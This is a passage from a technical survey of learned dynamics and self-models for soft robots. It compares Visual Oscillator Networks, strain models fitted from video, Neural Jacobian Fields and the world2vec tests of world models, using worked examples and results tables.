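An error of 15 kilopascals also doesn't necessarily mean a large error in the pose. Raising the pressure on both sides of a segment bends it very little, so quite different pressures can produce similar pictures. Krauss and colleagues also found the reverse problem, which matters more for choosing a model: a low image error in long rollouts didn't guarantee accurate pressures. This agrees with the control tests of CON and of Embed to Control.

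### Reading the forces at untried pressures

Krauss and colleagues also ran all six models through three stress tests in simulation. In the first, each model had to hold 50 recorded poses for 10 seconds at constant pressure. In the second, the pressures rose smoothly beyond the training range and stayed there. In the third, the pressures oscillated and then dropped, after which the predicted robot should have returned to rest. The models with ABCD drifted less in all three tests than the same models without it. The Koopman model and the VON gave the most reasonable predictions.

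The VON's force diagram explains why its prediction stayed stable in the second test. The air pressure pushes the robot mostly to the right, and the springs pull it back towards rest. At a constant pressure, the two balance where

K·(z − z₀) = B(u)

For one oscillator with a stiffness of 25, an air force of 15 gives a balance point 0.6 from the rest position. If the mass overshoots to 0.7, the spring's pull of 17.5 exceeds the air force and brings it back. At 0.5, the spring pulls with only 12.5, so the air pushes the mass farther out. Damping removes the remaining motion, and the mass settles at 0.6.

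The same argument works at any constant pressure because training keeps the stiffness matrix positive definite, so a VON always has a stable pose. The location of that pose depends on B, a neural network trained without examples at these pressures. If the true force were 13 instead of 15, the real balance point would be 0.52, but the diagram would look just as well balanced. The simulation couldn't reveal such an error because it compared the prediction with a picture designed in the simulator, not a recording. The six hardware tasks with poses slightly beyond the recorded range are better evidence, and the robot reached those targets accurately under the VON's commands.

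Some soft robots don't settle under a constant command. When a very flexible arm stands upright and leans to one side, gravity pulls it further over. If the material resists with a stiffness of 2 and gravity acts like a stiffness of −3, the total is −1 and the arm falls away from the upright pose. *Stabilizing Low-Stiffness Soft Robots at Unstable Equilibria* (2026) gives the general rule that, under a constant command, a balanced pose is unstable if the potential energy curves downwards in any direction. A VON, like CON, can't represent such a pose. Its diagram would show springs pulling the arm back when the real arm would fall.

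## Strain models: physical parameters estimated from a soft robot's tracked shape

The stiffnesses in a VON are in latent units, so an engineer can't compare them with a pull test on the robot's material. *Learning Low-Dimensional Strain Models of Soft Robots* (Valadas, Stölzle and colleagues, 2024) obtains stiffnesses in newtons by assuming more physics. The method starts from the equation of motion of a flexible rod and uses video, without neural networks, to find how many segments the rod needs and how stiff each one is.

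Valadas and colleagues presented the work at the RoboSoft conference in 2025. Further numbers come from Valadas's 2024 master's thesis, *Low-Dimensional Kinematic and Dynamic Model Identification for Planar Continuum Soft Robots*. All the robots were simulated and moved in a plane.

### Describing a shape with three strains

A strain measures how far a piece of material has deformed from its original shape. A flat model of a robot needs three:

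- Bending strain is curvature, the angle the robot turns through per metre of length. A 100-millimetre segment with a bending strain of 10 per metre turns through 1 radian, or 57 degrees.
- Shear strain is sideways displacement divided by length. If the end of that segment slides 5 millimetres sideways without turning, the shear strain is 0.05.
- Axial strain is the change in length divided by the original length. If the segment stretches to 110 millimetres, the axial strain is 0.1.

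The piecewise-constant-strain model represents the robot as a series of segments, with each strain constant along a segment but changing over time. Six numbers therefore describe the shape of a two-segment robot. If the example segment only bends, its end is 84 millimetres along the original axis and 46 millimetres to the side.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a camera measures the two coordinates and the angle of a segment's end relative to its start, these three numbers are enough to calculate the three strains. This formula replaces the encoder used in the earlier models.

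To get the measurements, Valadas and colleagues rendered video of each robot with 21 evenly spaced marks along its body. Standard image-processing software found each mark's outline and fitted a rectangle to it, which gave the mark's position and angle.

### Merging segments that deform alike

The program starts with 20 segments, one between each pair of neighbouring marks, and calculates their strains in every frame. It scales each strain by its range, because bending strains reached 60 per metre while the other two stayed within 0.3. It then measures how much each segment differs from the next, merges neighbours whose average difference is 0.2 or less, and recalculates the strains. It repeats this until no pairs are left to merge.

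For a robot with segments of 70 and 100 millimetres, the program estimated lengths of 68 and 102. It could place the boundary only at a mark, and the marks were 8.5 millimetres apart, so 68 was the closest it could get to 70. It also chose the nearest marks for a robot with segments of 50, 100 and 60 millimetres, giving estimates of 52.5, 94.5 and 63. The average position error along the body was below 0.25 millimetres for both robots.

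These boundaries were easy to find because the simulated strains jumped there. The researchers also tried a 150-millimetre robot whose curvature changed steadily from one end to the other. The differences between neighbours all lay between about 0.064 and 0.070, so a limit of 0.2 would have merged the whole robot into one segment. They instead varied the limit within this range and plotted the shape error for models with two to eight segments. An engineer can use this plot to decide when adding another segment reduces the error too little to justify a larger model.

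Valadas and colleagues chose three segments, which gave an average error of 0.75 millimetres, or 0.5% of the robot's length. The segments were 7.5, 105 and 37.5 millimetres long, but the robot had no joins where the segments met. It would be wrong to read a segment boundary as a physical part unless the strain differences peak clearly there. *Structure-Preserving Model Order Reduction* (2025) instead uses autoencoders (paired encoders and decoders) to learn a compact description of varying strain.

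### Fitting the equation of motion

Once the program has the segments, it fits this equation:

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + G(q) + K·q + D·q̇ = τ

The vector q contains the strains, M is the mass matrix, and C accounts for the forces from parts of the robot swinging around one another. G represents gravity, K stiffness, D damping and τ the actuator forces. The equation is derived from a Lagrangian, as in Zhong and Leonard's model, but here the form of every energy term is known and only the coefficients are unknown.

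The strains enter the equation in complicated ways, but each unknown coefficient just multiplies a quantity that the program can calculate from the video. The background section's oscillator, m·a + d·v + k·x = F, shows why this makes fitting easy. Suppose three frames give these measurements:

| x | v | a | F | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −25 | 0 | −25m + k = 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.2k = 5 |
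| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3m + d = 5 |

The middle row gives k = 25, the top row then gives m = 1, and the bottom row gives d = 2. Real measurements contain errors, so the program uses thousands of frames and finds the coefficients that minimize the total squared error in the force. This method, least squares, needs one matrix calculation and no gradual training. The model has 54 coefficients for a one-segment robot and 444 for a two-segment robot.

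Valadas and colleagues assume that the force on each strain is known, which fixes the physical units. Zhong and Leonard's model and the VON also have to learn how commands become forces, so they leave the scale undetermined.

Four seconds of motion were enough for the fit. The researchers simulated eight half-second clips at 1,000 frames per second, with random actuator forces that changed every 10 milliseconds. The program estimated velocities and accelerations by fitting a smooth curve to each run of 25 frames.

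### Removing strains that are too stiff to matter

Some robots bend easily but hardly shear or stretch. Keeping these stiff strains in the model adds coefficients and very fast vibrations that rarely matter for control. So after each fit, the program removes any strain whose stiffness is above a limit and fits the smaller model again.

The researchers tested this on a one-segment robot with a very high shear stiffness. The first fit gave a stiffness of 1,200 newtons, at which a sideways force of 1 newton moves the end of the 100-millimetre segment by only 0.08 millimetres. The estimate was above the limit of 168 newtons, so the program removed shear, which reduced the number of coefficients from 54 to 29.

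The smaller model was slightly more accurate, with an average tip error of 4.57 millimetres over seven seconds, compared with 5.14 for the model that included shear. It also estimated the bending stiffness more accurately, at 4% below the true value instead of 15% below. Valadas and colleagues suggest that least squares can estimate the coefficients more accurately when there are fewer of them.

The engineer has to choose the limit, based on the robot's cross-section and the largest shear modulus a soft material is likely to have. The modulus measures the stiffness of the material itself, whatever its shape. The paper gives a single maximum of 100 megapascals for stretching and shear, which would raise the shear limit a thousandfold and leave shear in the model. But according to Valadas, the maximum for shear was 0.1 megapascals. Multiplying this by the cross-sectional area gives 126 newtons,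 so the limit of 168 newtons seems to include a correction factor of 4/3.

The thesis also lists the simulator's material constants, which let us calculate the true stiffnesses. The table compares them with the estimates, assuming that the simulator uses the same factor of 4/3 for shear. Each cell gives the true value and then the estimate:

| Simulated segment | Bending (N·m², times 1,000) | Shear (N) | Axial (N) |
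|---|---|---|---|
| One-segment robot | 1.26 / 1.20 | 1.68 / 1.55 | 12.6 / 11.4 |
| Two-segment robot, first segment | 1.26 / 1.07 | 1.68 / 1.31 | 12.6 / 10.9 |
| Two-segment robot, second segment | 1.13 / 1.11 | 5.03 / 4.28 | 11.3 / 9.60 |

All nine estimates are too low, by 2% to 22%, even though the video had no added noise. One possible cause is the smoothing over 25 milliseconds, which blurs the sudden changes in acceleration when the forces change. The estimates still show that the second segment resists shear about three times as strongly as the first.

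### Measurement noise

The researchers then added random errors to the marks in the training data. For the one-segment robot, errors of typically 0.5 millimetres and 1 degree raised the average tip error from 4.9 to 13.7 millimetres. For the two-segment robot, smaller errors, typically 0.1 millimetres and 0.5 degrees, raised it from 5.2 to 16.8 millimetres.

The paper emphasises that the model stayed stable despite this noise, but Valadas reports in the thesis that this was the most noise the two-segment model could tolerate. With more noise, the fitted mass matrix was no longer positive definite, so some pushes would accelerate the model in the wrong direction, and its predictions diverged. Least squares adjusts all 444 coefficients separately and doesn't require them to describe a physically possible robot. CON can't fail this way because its matrices are always positive definite.

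Noise is so damaging because the fit requires accelerations. At 1,000 frames per second, an error of 0.1 millimetres in one position changes the acceleration calculated from three successive frames by at least 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. Smoothing reduces this error but can't remove it entirely.

### Predicting motion under stronger commands

Valadas and colleagues compared their model of the two-segment robot with a neural ODE, a CON and a Lagrangian neural network, which learns the energy terms with general networks. All of them received measured positions and angles instead of images. The test lasted seven seconds and used smoothly oscillating forces. The forces along the robot's axis were about ten times as strong as in training. The table gives the average position error at three points on the 170-millimetre robot:

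| Model | Half a second of training data | Seven-second test |
|---|---|---|
| Strain model | 3.1 mm | 9.8 mm |
| Neural ODE | 10.4 mm | 245.6 mm |
| CON | 12.9 mm | 789.5 mm |
| Lagrangian neural network | 550.8 mm | diverged |

The strain model's error was 25 times smaller than the next-best model's. CON's error was more than four times the robot's length, although its equations guarantee stability. In this version of CON, the marks' positions were a linear function of the oscillators' positions, so a strong force could move a predicted mark beyond the robot's reach.

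The strain model was also given 21 marks, while the other models were given three because they overfitted the training data when given all 21. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because two of the three marks were at the ends of the segments that the merging step had found, and those two are enough to calculate all six strains. But the other models had to predict nine coordinates for a robot with only six independent strains, and learn how the coordinates were related.

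The simulator gave the strain model a larger advantage because both used the same kind of equation. The simulated material's stiffness stayed constant at any strain, so an equation fitted to weak forces also held for strong ones. Real silicone may stiffen as it stretches. Only the robot with steadily changing curvature broke the model's assumptions, and the researchers tested its shape but not its motion. The result therefore shows how useful the right equation is when forces exceed the training range, but not how well this equation describes a real robot.

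### Controlling the simulated robot

The controller has the same form as the one for CON, with a separate gravity term in the feedforward part. Its targets are strains, so an engineer can specify a curvature directly. It doesn't need a network to turn latent forces into commands, because the simulated robot has a separate actuator for every strain.

Based on the stiffness table, stretching the first segment of the two-segment robot by 10% takes 1.26 newtons, but the learned stiffness gives only 1.09. The feedback term that accumulates past error has to supply the remaining 0.17 newtons.

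Valadas and colleagues had the two-segment robot reach seven random sets of strains in turn. Bending followed its targets closely. The feedforward part left small errors in shear and axial strain, which the accumulating term removed. The researchers plot these results but don't report error values or compare against another controller, so we can't tell how much the learned model improved control.

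### What real video would require

The camera would have to see every mark throughout the motion, and its scale would have to be known to convert pixels to the metres the program uses. Precision is a particular concern because of the noise results. If a 640-pixel-wide image covers 320 millimetres, one pixel is half a millimetre, so an error of 0.1 millimetres is a fifth of a pixel. The marks may not be essential, since *AFT* (2025) describes tracking the shape of a real two-segment silicone arm without them, using a single depth camera.

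In three dimensions, each segment has six strains, because it can also twist and can bend and shear in two directions. The camera system must measure the full position and orientation of each mark, even when the robot's own body blocks a camera's view. Valadas and colleagues consider this difficult but possible with cameras alone, and suggest motion capture as an alternative.

Real robots also rarely have an actuator for every strain. The two-segment robot of Krauss and colleagues has four independent pressures, too few to control six strains separately. Someone would also have to work out the force that each pressure produces. The detailed finite element simulation in *An End-to-End Framework for Modelling Pneumatic Soft Robots* (2026) needed a fitted linear conversion between real and simulated pressures. It gave material constants within the expected range for a real 3D-printed robot.

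Nobody seems to have published a hardware test of the full strain method, and in 2025 Stölzle still reported only simulated tests. In the closest later experiment, Stölzle, Gribonval and colleagues (*SoRoMoX*, 2026) fitted a related model, in which strain can vary along a segment, to a real tapered arm pulled by tendons. A motion-capture system measured four markers while the arm held 22 poses. Fitting the material constants reduced the marker error from 56.9 to 19.3 millimetres.

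An engineer can check one of these constants, the density, by dividing the arm's mass by its volume. This gives 1,310 kilograms per cubic metre, close to the fitted value of 1,320. But the fitted Poisson's ratio, which describes how much the material narrows when stretched, was 0.45, the same as the optimiser's starting value. The poses may have contained too little information to determine it.

Stölzle and colleagues then trained a neural network to add correcting forces, which reduced the error to 6.9 millimetres. The network was trained on about 90% of the 22 poses used to measure this error, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on new poses. The correction also can't be read as a material property. Because the arm was at rest in every pose, the experiment couldn't measure damping or test predictions of motion.

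*Physical Human-Robot Interaction for Grasping in Augmented Reality via Rigid-Soft Robot Synergy* (2026) describes a fit that used motion. The researchers released a real soft arm from a fully bent pose and tracked its swings with six infrared cameras. But they based the arm's mass on its material and geometry rather than estimating it from the recordings.

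## Neural Jacobian Fields: learning which motor command moves which part

The strain method needs an equation of motion and known actuator forces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed neither in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*. Their model learns only how each point on a robot moves when the commands change slightly. They called it a Neural Jacobian Field in their 2024 preprint and a visuomotor Jacobian field in the *Nature* version.

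### One matrix for every point

For this model, the Jacobian J is a table of how much each coordinate of one point on the robot changes when each command changes:

δx = J·δu

The small change in the commands is δu, the resulting movement of the point is δx, and J has one column for each command. Suppose two motors move a fingertip in a flat plane, with this matrix in millimetres per degree:

J = [2, 1; 0, 1]

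Turning motor 1 by one degree moves the fingertip 2 millimetres right. Turning motor 2 by one degree moves it 1 millimetre right and 1 millimetre up. If motor 1 turns by 3 degrees and motor 2 turns back by 2 degrees, the fingertip moves 4 millimetres right and 2 millimetres down.

A controller solves the same equation for the command. To move the fingertip 5 millimetres right and 1 up, it has to turn motor 2 by 1 degree, since only that motor moves the fingertip up. This also moves the fingertip 1 millimetre right, so the controller turns motor 1 by 2 degrees to move it the other 4.

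The matrix changes with the robot's pose, and engineers normally calculate it from the joint angles. Li and colleagues estimate it from a photograph instead. For any point in space, the program finds the pixel where that point would appear, then passes the image features at that pixel and the point's coordinates to a small network. The network outputs J, along with a colour and a density, which is high where the robot's body is. The colours and densities form a neural radiance field, a 3D model that a program can draw from any viewpoint.

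The equation holds only for small movements. If a 100-millimetre link turns about one end, its Jacobian predicts that the tip moves sideways in a straight line, by 1.75 millimetres per degree. The real tip follows an arc, so the prediction is wrong by 0.14 millimetres for a 3-degree turn and by about 14 millimetres for a 30-degree turn.

### Training on settled poses

Li and colleagues placed twelve depth cameras, which record the distance to each pixel as well as its colour, around each robot. Collecting the data and training the network then worked as follows:

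1. The program sends a random command, within a safe range that a person has chosen for each motor. It waits for the robot to settle and takes a picture with every camera.
2. It changes the command by a random amount, waits again and takes twelve more pictures.
3. Existing software compares each camera's two pictures and estimates how far every pixel moved. This record of movement is called optical flow.
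4. The network receives the earlier picture from one camera and computes J and the density throughout the scene. The program moves each point by J·δu and draws the movement as a second camera would record it.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the drawn and measured flow. It also compares the drawn colours and depths with the second camera's picture.

The method needs the second camera because movement directly towards a camera hardly shifts the pixels in its image, while a camera at the side records the movement clearly. The researchers also tried a version that took depth as an input and skipped this drawing step. It failed to separate the effects of different actuators, probably because it lacked supervision from several viewpoints.

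The formula J·δu also helps the model handle new commands. Once the network has found the effect of each motor at a pose, the formula adds up the effects of any combination of small motor changes. A network that predicts movement directly from the image and command has to learn these combinations from examples. In tests on real and simulated robots, such networks generalised much less well to new poses and commands.

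Two to three hours of recording is a lot for a single robot. *Rapid Learning of Dexterous In-Hand Pen Writing through Real-Time Jacobian Estimation* (2026) describes an older alternative that estimates the Jacobian from the robot's commands and the movements they cause, while the robot works.

### Control from one camera

After training, the controller needs only one ordinary camera. A person supplies a video of the robot performing the task, for example under remote control. Tracking software follows points on the robot in this video and finds the same points in the live image. The controller then searches for the small command change that brings the predicted positions of the points closest to their target positions from the video, sends that command change, and checks the next image. Once the points are close enough, it moves on to the next target positions.

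This feedback makes up for errors in J. Suppose the model predicts that the fingertip moves 2 millimetres per degree of motor rotation, but it actually moves 1.5. If the fingertip is 10 millimetres from its target, the controller turns the motor by 5 degrees, which moves the fingertip only 7.5 millimetres. The next correction reduces the remaining 2.5 millimetres to about 0.6.

The table gives average results for the four robots. The preprint by Li and colleagues measures motion prediction in pixels, on 640 × 480 images.

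| Robot | Approximate cost | Commands | Motion prediction error | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro, a rigid four-fingered hand | over $15,000 | 16 | 1.3 pixels | 2.6° per joint, 3.7 mm per fingertip |
| 3D-printed pneumatic hand | $300 | 15 | 1.2 pixels | 5.0 millibar |
| Soft wrist-like platform | $1,200 | 4 | 3.6 pixels | 7.3 mm with added weight |
| Poppy Ergo Jr, a home-assembled arm | $270 | 6 | 6.8 pixels | 5.3 mm |

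The researchers measured the Allegro hand's errors with its built-in joint sensors, which the controller didn't use. For the pneumatic hand, they compared air pressures, which don't show how far the fingers were from their targets.

The soft platform was the hardest test of feedback. The researchers glued a rod to its top and hung 350 grams of weights from the rod, so the platform tilted even at rest. The training data contained no such load, but the controller still completed a rotation and ended 7.3 millimetres from the target.

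The Poppy arm drew a square and the letters M, I and T in the air, although the training data contained no such movements. Of the four robots, it had the least accurate motion predictions because its gears have backlash, or slack. A photograph doesn't show how much slack remains, so the network can't predict whether the next small command will move the arm, and the controller has to rely on feedback.

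Feedback can hide a wrong Jacobian, so checking the matrices directly is more informative. Li and colleagues compared the Allegro hand's learned Jacobians with ones calculated from an expert's model of the hand. After they aligned the two sets, the directions of movement differed by 7 degrees on average. For a movement of 10 millimetres, that is a sideways error of about 1.2 millimetres. The comparison doesn't test whether the predicted movements are the right size.

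### Reading the coloured map

An engineer can give each command a colour and then colour every point on the robot by how strongly each command moves it. In Li and colleagues' maps, each finger of a hand shows the colours of its own motors, although nobody labelled the fingers or gave the program the motors' locations. The program picked the training commands at random, so a command that consistently precedes a movement very likely caused it, and the map therefore shows cause and effect.

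The colours don't show the direction of movement. In the example above, motor 1's column has a length of 2 and motor 2's has a length of about 1.4, so the fingertip would show somewhat more of motor 1's colour. To see that motor 2 also lifts the fingertip, the engineer has to look at the matrix or draw the movement as an arrow.

The map also describes the robot as it was during training. If a cable comes loose later, the robot may look the same in the photograph, and the network will still colour the finger as though the motor worked. An engineer could find the fault by sending a small command and comparing the predicted movement with the real one. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* notes that the network needs retraining for each robot.

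*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a simpler map, with a matrix for each pixel instead of each 3D point. A video generator produces a short video of the robot performing a task, and the learned Jacobian turns the movement between frames into commands. In simulation, this approach turned a cube in an Allegro hand in 70% of trials and succeeded in 94% of trials with a Panda arm. With the same video generator, a general network that computed commands directly from pairs of frames never succeeded at either task.

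The Jacobian wasn't always better, though. Another general network, which received optical flow, recovered the simulated Panda arm's commands with about half the Jacobian's error (0.09 against 0.19). On basic tasks with a real Panda arm, the Jacobian system succeeded 60% of the time. In the failed trials, the generated video showed the task being completed, but the system didn't convert it to commands accurately enough.

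### Why the map cannot forecast a swing

A Jacobian field relates a change in the commands to a change in the robot's resting pose. It has no masses, stiffnesses or velocities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes quasi-static motion, which is slow enough that the robot is always close to rest, and that it doesn't account for the swings that inertia causes.

The oscillator from the background section shows that the Jacobian doesn't describe how a system moves before it settles. The oscillator's spring has a stiffness of 25, so a constant force F holds it at x = F/25, and the Jacobian of this resting position with respect to force is 1/25 = 0.04. If the force rises suddenly from 0 to 5, the Jacobian correctly predicts that the mass will settle at 0.2. But with mass m = 1 and damping d = 2, the mass first overshoots to about 0.31. With d = 10, it doesn't overshoot at all. The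 Jacobian is 0.04 in both cases because mass and damping don't affect where the oscillator comes to rest.

Stiffness affects the Jacobian, but an engineer can't separate its effect from that of the motor's strength. The learned energy in Zhong and Leonard's model has a similar ambiguity. An engineer can draw stiffness arrows and masses from a Visual Oscillator Network, but not from a Neural Jacobian Field.

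A program could still try to predict a long movement by adding up many small ones, but this would give only a series of resting poses, without the timing or the swings between them. Those poses can also be less accurate. In *Learning a Resolution-Consistent Jacobian Field for Bio-Inspired Rigid-Soft Finger*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapted Li and colleagues' training method to a tendon-driven finger with motion sensors instead of a camera. They found that dividing each command into smaller steps raised the error at the middle joint by 14.8%, although it should have made the predictions more accurate.

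They attribute this to training on only the measured poses at the start and end of each command, which let the Jacobian take any value at the poses in between. They trained another model on estimated intermediate poses as well, and its two ways of predicting differed by only 0.22% on average. Like the first model, it had no velocity among its inputs, so it couldn't forecast a swing.

A camera also may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, which determines whether the same leg command pushes the body forward or only moves the leg. Li and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors.

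### Self-models of the body's shape

Other robots learn a model of their whole shape from images. Yu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Shape-Interpretable Visual Self-Modeling Enables Geometry-Aware Continuum Robot Control*, used a 300-millimetre robot with three segments that cables bend, and two cameras that cost $11 each. Their program separates the robot from the background, thins its outline to a centre line and fits three Bézier curves to the line. Each curve depends on three control points:

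b(s) = (1 − s)²·p₀ + 2(1 − s)s·p₁ + s²·p₂

As s goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from p₀ to p₂ and bends towards p₁, usually without reaching it. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ at (0, 0), (0, 50) and (30, 90), the curve is at (7.5, 47.5) when s = 0.5. Neighbouring curves share an end point and the base is fixed, which leaves six movable points in each view. The two views together have 12 such points, or 24 coordinates, and a person can draw all the points on the camera images.

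A neural ODE predicts how these numbers change under a command, and a second predicts how the tip moves. The researchers trained both on 1,000 samples. To get a Jacobian for control, the program raises and lowers each command slightly in the model and compares the predicted results.

In one test, the robot reached a target shape and tip position within 10 seconds, with a largest shape error of 4 pixels (1.56% of the image width) and a tip error of 3 millimetres. While the tip followed figure-eight paths, the shape error stayed within 2.5 pixels and the tip error within 6 millimetres, or 2% of the robot's length. A separate tracking system measured the tip position from a marker, without using the two cheap cameras.

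Using two views prevents a mistake that a single camera can't detect, because different 3D shapes can look identical from one side. An earlier single-camera method matched the target in its own view but was clearly wrong in the other. The controller can also use the readable curves to avoid obstacles, by finding the point on the robot closest to the obstacle and pushing it away. If the robot and the obstacle are apart in at least one view, they can't be touching.

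Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't explicitly reconstruct the 3D shape. It controls the robot through two flat curves and measures the distance to an obstacle in pixels. Their model also describes less of the dynamics than the term "neural ODE" suggests, because its state contains the shape but not the velocity.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) needed only one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*. Their network takes a 3D point and the angles of an arm's four joints, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point. They trained it by comparing its predicted silhouettes with real ones, using 10,000 images for training and validation. Unlike a Jacobian field, the network can predict the arm's shape after a large change in joint angles without a new photograph.

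The real arm used this model to follow a spiral and move around obstacles whose positions the researchers supplied. When they replaced a link with a bent one, the predicted silhouette no longer matched the camera image, which revealed the damage. Retraining on new images corrected the model. But the method requires known joint angles, which a soft arm doesn't have, and it learns only from poses the arm has already reached.

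A good match to images doesn't prove that such a model has the right geometry. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) gives each joint a readable axis, the line that the joint turns around or slides along. Chen and Tan compared two versions of the model for a simulated Panda arm, which differed only in whether these axes came from images or from measured movements of the arm's tip. The versions' image scores were only 0.55 decibels apart, but their average tip errors were 34.2 and 2.5 millimetres, respectively. When the background was changed from white to black, the less accurate version got the better image score.

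On a real six-joint arm, the version with measured axes predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. The standard model did better when the arm had to reach targets without feedback. On the 12 targets that both completed, its median error was 4.8 millimetres, compared with 6.0 for the version with measured axes. Chen and Tan recommend checking any self-model intended for control against independent measurements of the robot's position or joint axes.

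## world2vec: testing whether a world model's dynamics match the real system

Researchers often judge a learned world model mainly by its success at a control task, but a model can succeed despite errors in its dynamics. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained latent models to reproduce a system's motion over long rollouts and directly tested how well they did so. One version of their method also expresses the learned dynamics as equations.

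### World models built for control

Researchers call a general-purpose latent dynamics model a world model. Schmidt and colleagues compared theirs with three well-known kinds:

- DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards, which are the points a simulator gives for doing a task well. It trains a controller on rollouts of its own model.
- TD-MPC2 has no image decoder. It learns to predict latent states and rewards, and uses both to plan its commands.
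- A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the latent numbers of the next frame, without drawing the frame and without using rewards.

The JEPA in the comparison was LeWorldModel (LeWM), which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained with only two loss terms. One is the error in the predicted latent numbers. The other keeps those numbers spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, so the encoder can't give every frame the same numbers. For control, LeWM uses model predictive control with an encoded picture of the goal.

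### Encoding the future and evolving the present

There are two ways to get the latent state at a later moment. A program can wait and encode the new video frames, or it can encode the present frames and let the learned dynamics run forward under the same commands. If the model is right, both give the same result:

evolve(encode(now), commands) = encode(later)

Suppose a cart moves from position 3 to position 4 in one second. If the encoder outputs twice the position plus 1, it gives 7 before the move and 9 after, so the learned dynamics must turn 7 into 9. The latent numbers must contain the whole state and change as the real system does, but they don't have to equal the true positions.

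Schmidt and colleagues use this condition as the training loss. The encoder takes three successive frames, so its output can include velocity. The dynamics part gives the latent state's rate of change, as in a neural ODE. Each training rollout predicts the latent state over 10 to 40 steps, and training reduces the squared differences between these predictions and the encodings of the real frames at the same moments. The loss also needs a term that prevents collapse. One version of world2vec uses LeWM's bell-curve term, and the other uses a contrastive term, which pushes the encodings of different moments apart.

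Training on long rollouts made the largest difference. When the bell-curve version trained on one step at a time, its score for one-second rollouts was 59% on a pendulum and 0% on a cart-pole. Training on 20-step rollouts raised the scores to 90% and 86%. A cart-pole hardly moves in one step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second, so even a poor model can have small one-step errors.

Predicting the rate of change instead of the next state helped less, raising the bell-curve version's average rollout score from 90.0% to 92.4% with 32 latent numbers and 20 training steps. It also lets an engineer change the time step after training. In one demonstration, a model trained at 10 frames per second controlled a simulated arm at 50 frames per second and earned a slightly higher reward than at its original rate (952 against 903).

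### Writing the dynamics as a short equation

The dynamics part can be a neural network or a weighted sum of simple terms, such as 1, z₁, z₂, z₁² and z₁·z₂. If most of the weights are zero, a person can read the remaining terms as an equation. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced this approach in 2016 as SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics.

A small example shows how a fit can set weights to zero. Suppose the true rule is ẋ = −2x, and somebody measures the rate ẋ at three positions with small errors:

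| Position x | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1.9 |

With x and x² as the candidate terms, ordinary least squares gives ẋ = −2x + 0.1x². This equation matches all three measurements exactly, but its x² term comes entirely from the measurement errors.

A sparse fit adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit, the fit has to minimise

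2(c₁ + 2)² + 2(c₂ − 0.1)² + 0.4(|c₁| + |c₂|)

where c₁ is the weight of x and c₂ the weight of x². The first two parts are the squared errors. The minimum is at c₁ = −1.9 and c₂ = 0, so the fitted rule is ẋ = −1.9x. The penalty has removed the false term, but it has also shrunk the true one by 5%. Fitting again with only the x term brings the weight back to −2.

The readable version of world2vec uses the same kind of penalty but has a harder problem to solve. The latent state and its rate of change are not measured, so training has to find the encoder and the weights together.

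### Three tests that don't need the true state

Schmidt and colleagues score each model in three ways, using only observations and commands:

- **Agreement between training runs.** They train the same model several times and look for a matrix and a constant that convert one run's latent numbers into another's. A score of 100% means that the conversion is exact, although the two runs may contain quite different parameters.
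- **Agreement of long rollouts.** They compare the latent state predicted one second ahead with the encoding of the real frames. A perfect prediction scores 100%, and always predicting the average scores 0%.
- **Retrieval of the right future.** They mix the encoding of the real future with 512 others and check whether the prediction is closest to the right one. Guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

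An encoder could make rollouts look accurate by keeping only what is easy to predict. The retrieval test can detect this, because such an encoder would give many different moments nearly the same encoding, and the program would often retrieve the wrong one.

### Pendulum, Reacher and cart-pole

All the control experiments used a neural network for the dynamics, so they produced no equations that a person could read. The three simulated tasks were swinging up a pendulum, touching a target with a two-link arm called Reacher, and swinging up a cart-pole.

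For each task, world2vec learned from 200,000 frames of video recorded under random commands. It received no rewards, only frames that showed the goal. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from rewards while practising the task, for up to a million steps. The table gives the three test scores, averaged over the tasks, and the reward on each task, out of a maximum of 1,000:

| Model | Parameters | Agreement between runs | One-second rollout | Retrieval | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | Cart-pole reward |
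|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 43.4% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 87.5% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 99.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, bell-curve | 0.3 million | 96.9% | 96.1% | 67.9% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 0.3 million | 95.5% | 97.7% | 70.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

#### High rewards with wrong dynamics

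TD-MPC2 earned 911 points on the pendulum, the highest reward on that task, but its average rollout score was 15.5%. Its rollout score on the pendulum alone was no better. In their companion study, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that when TD-MPC2 learned from images, it scored close to zero on both the pendulum and the cart-pole.

TD-MPC2 can succeed anyway because, besides its dynamics, it has networks that predict rewards, estimate the long-term value of a state and suggest good commands, and it sees a new image at every step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those networks and planned with the latent dynamics only. The image-trained models then earned much lower rewards on the pendulum and the cart-pole, while models with accurate rollouts did as well as before.

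The rollout tests used random commands, but a trained controller visits a narrower range of states, where its model might be more accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the tests on motions from each model's own controller. High rewards still occurred with inaccurate rollouts. In a TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 simulated tasks, they also found no correlation across tasks between the reward and the rollout score.

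Good control therefore doesn't show that a model's dynamics are right. An engineer who wants to predict how a robot will move under new commands has to test the model's rollouts separately.

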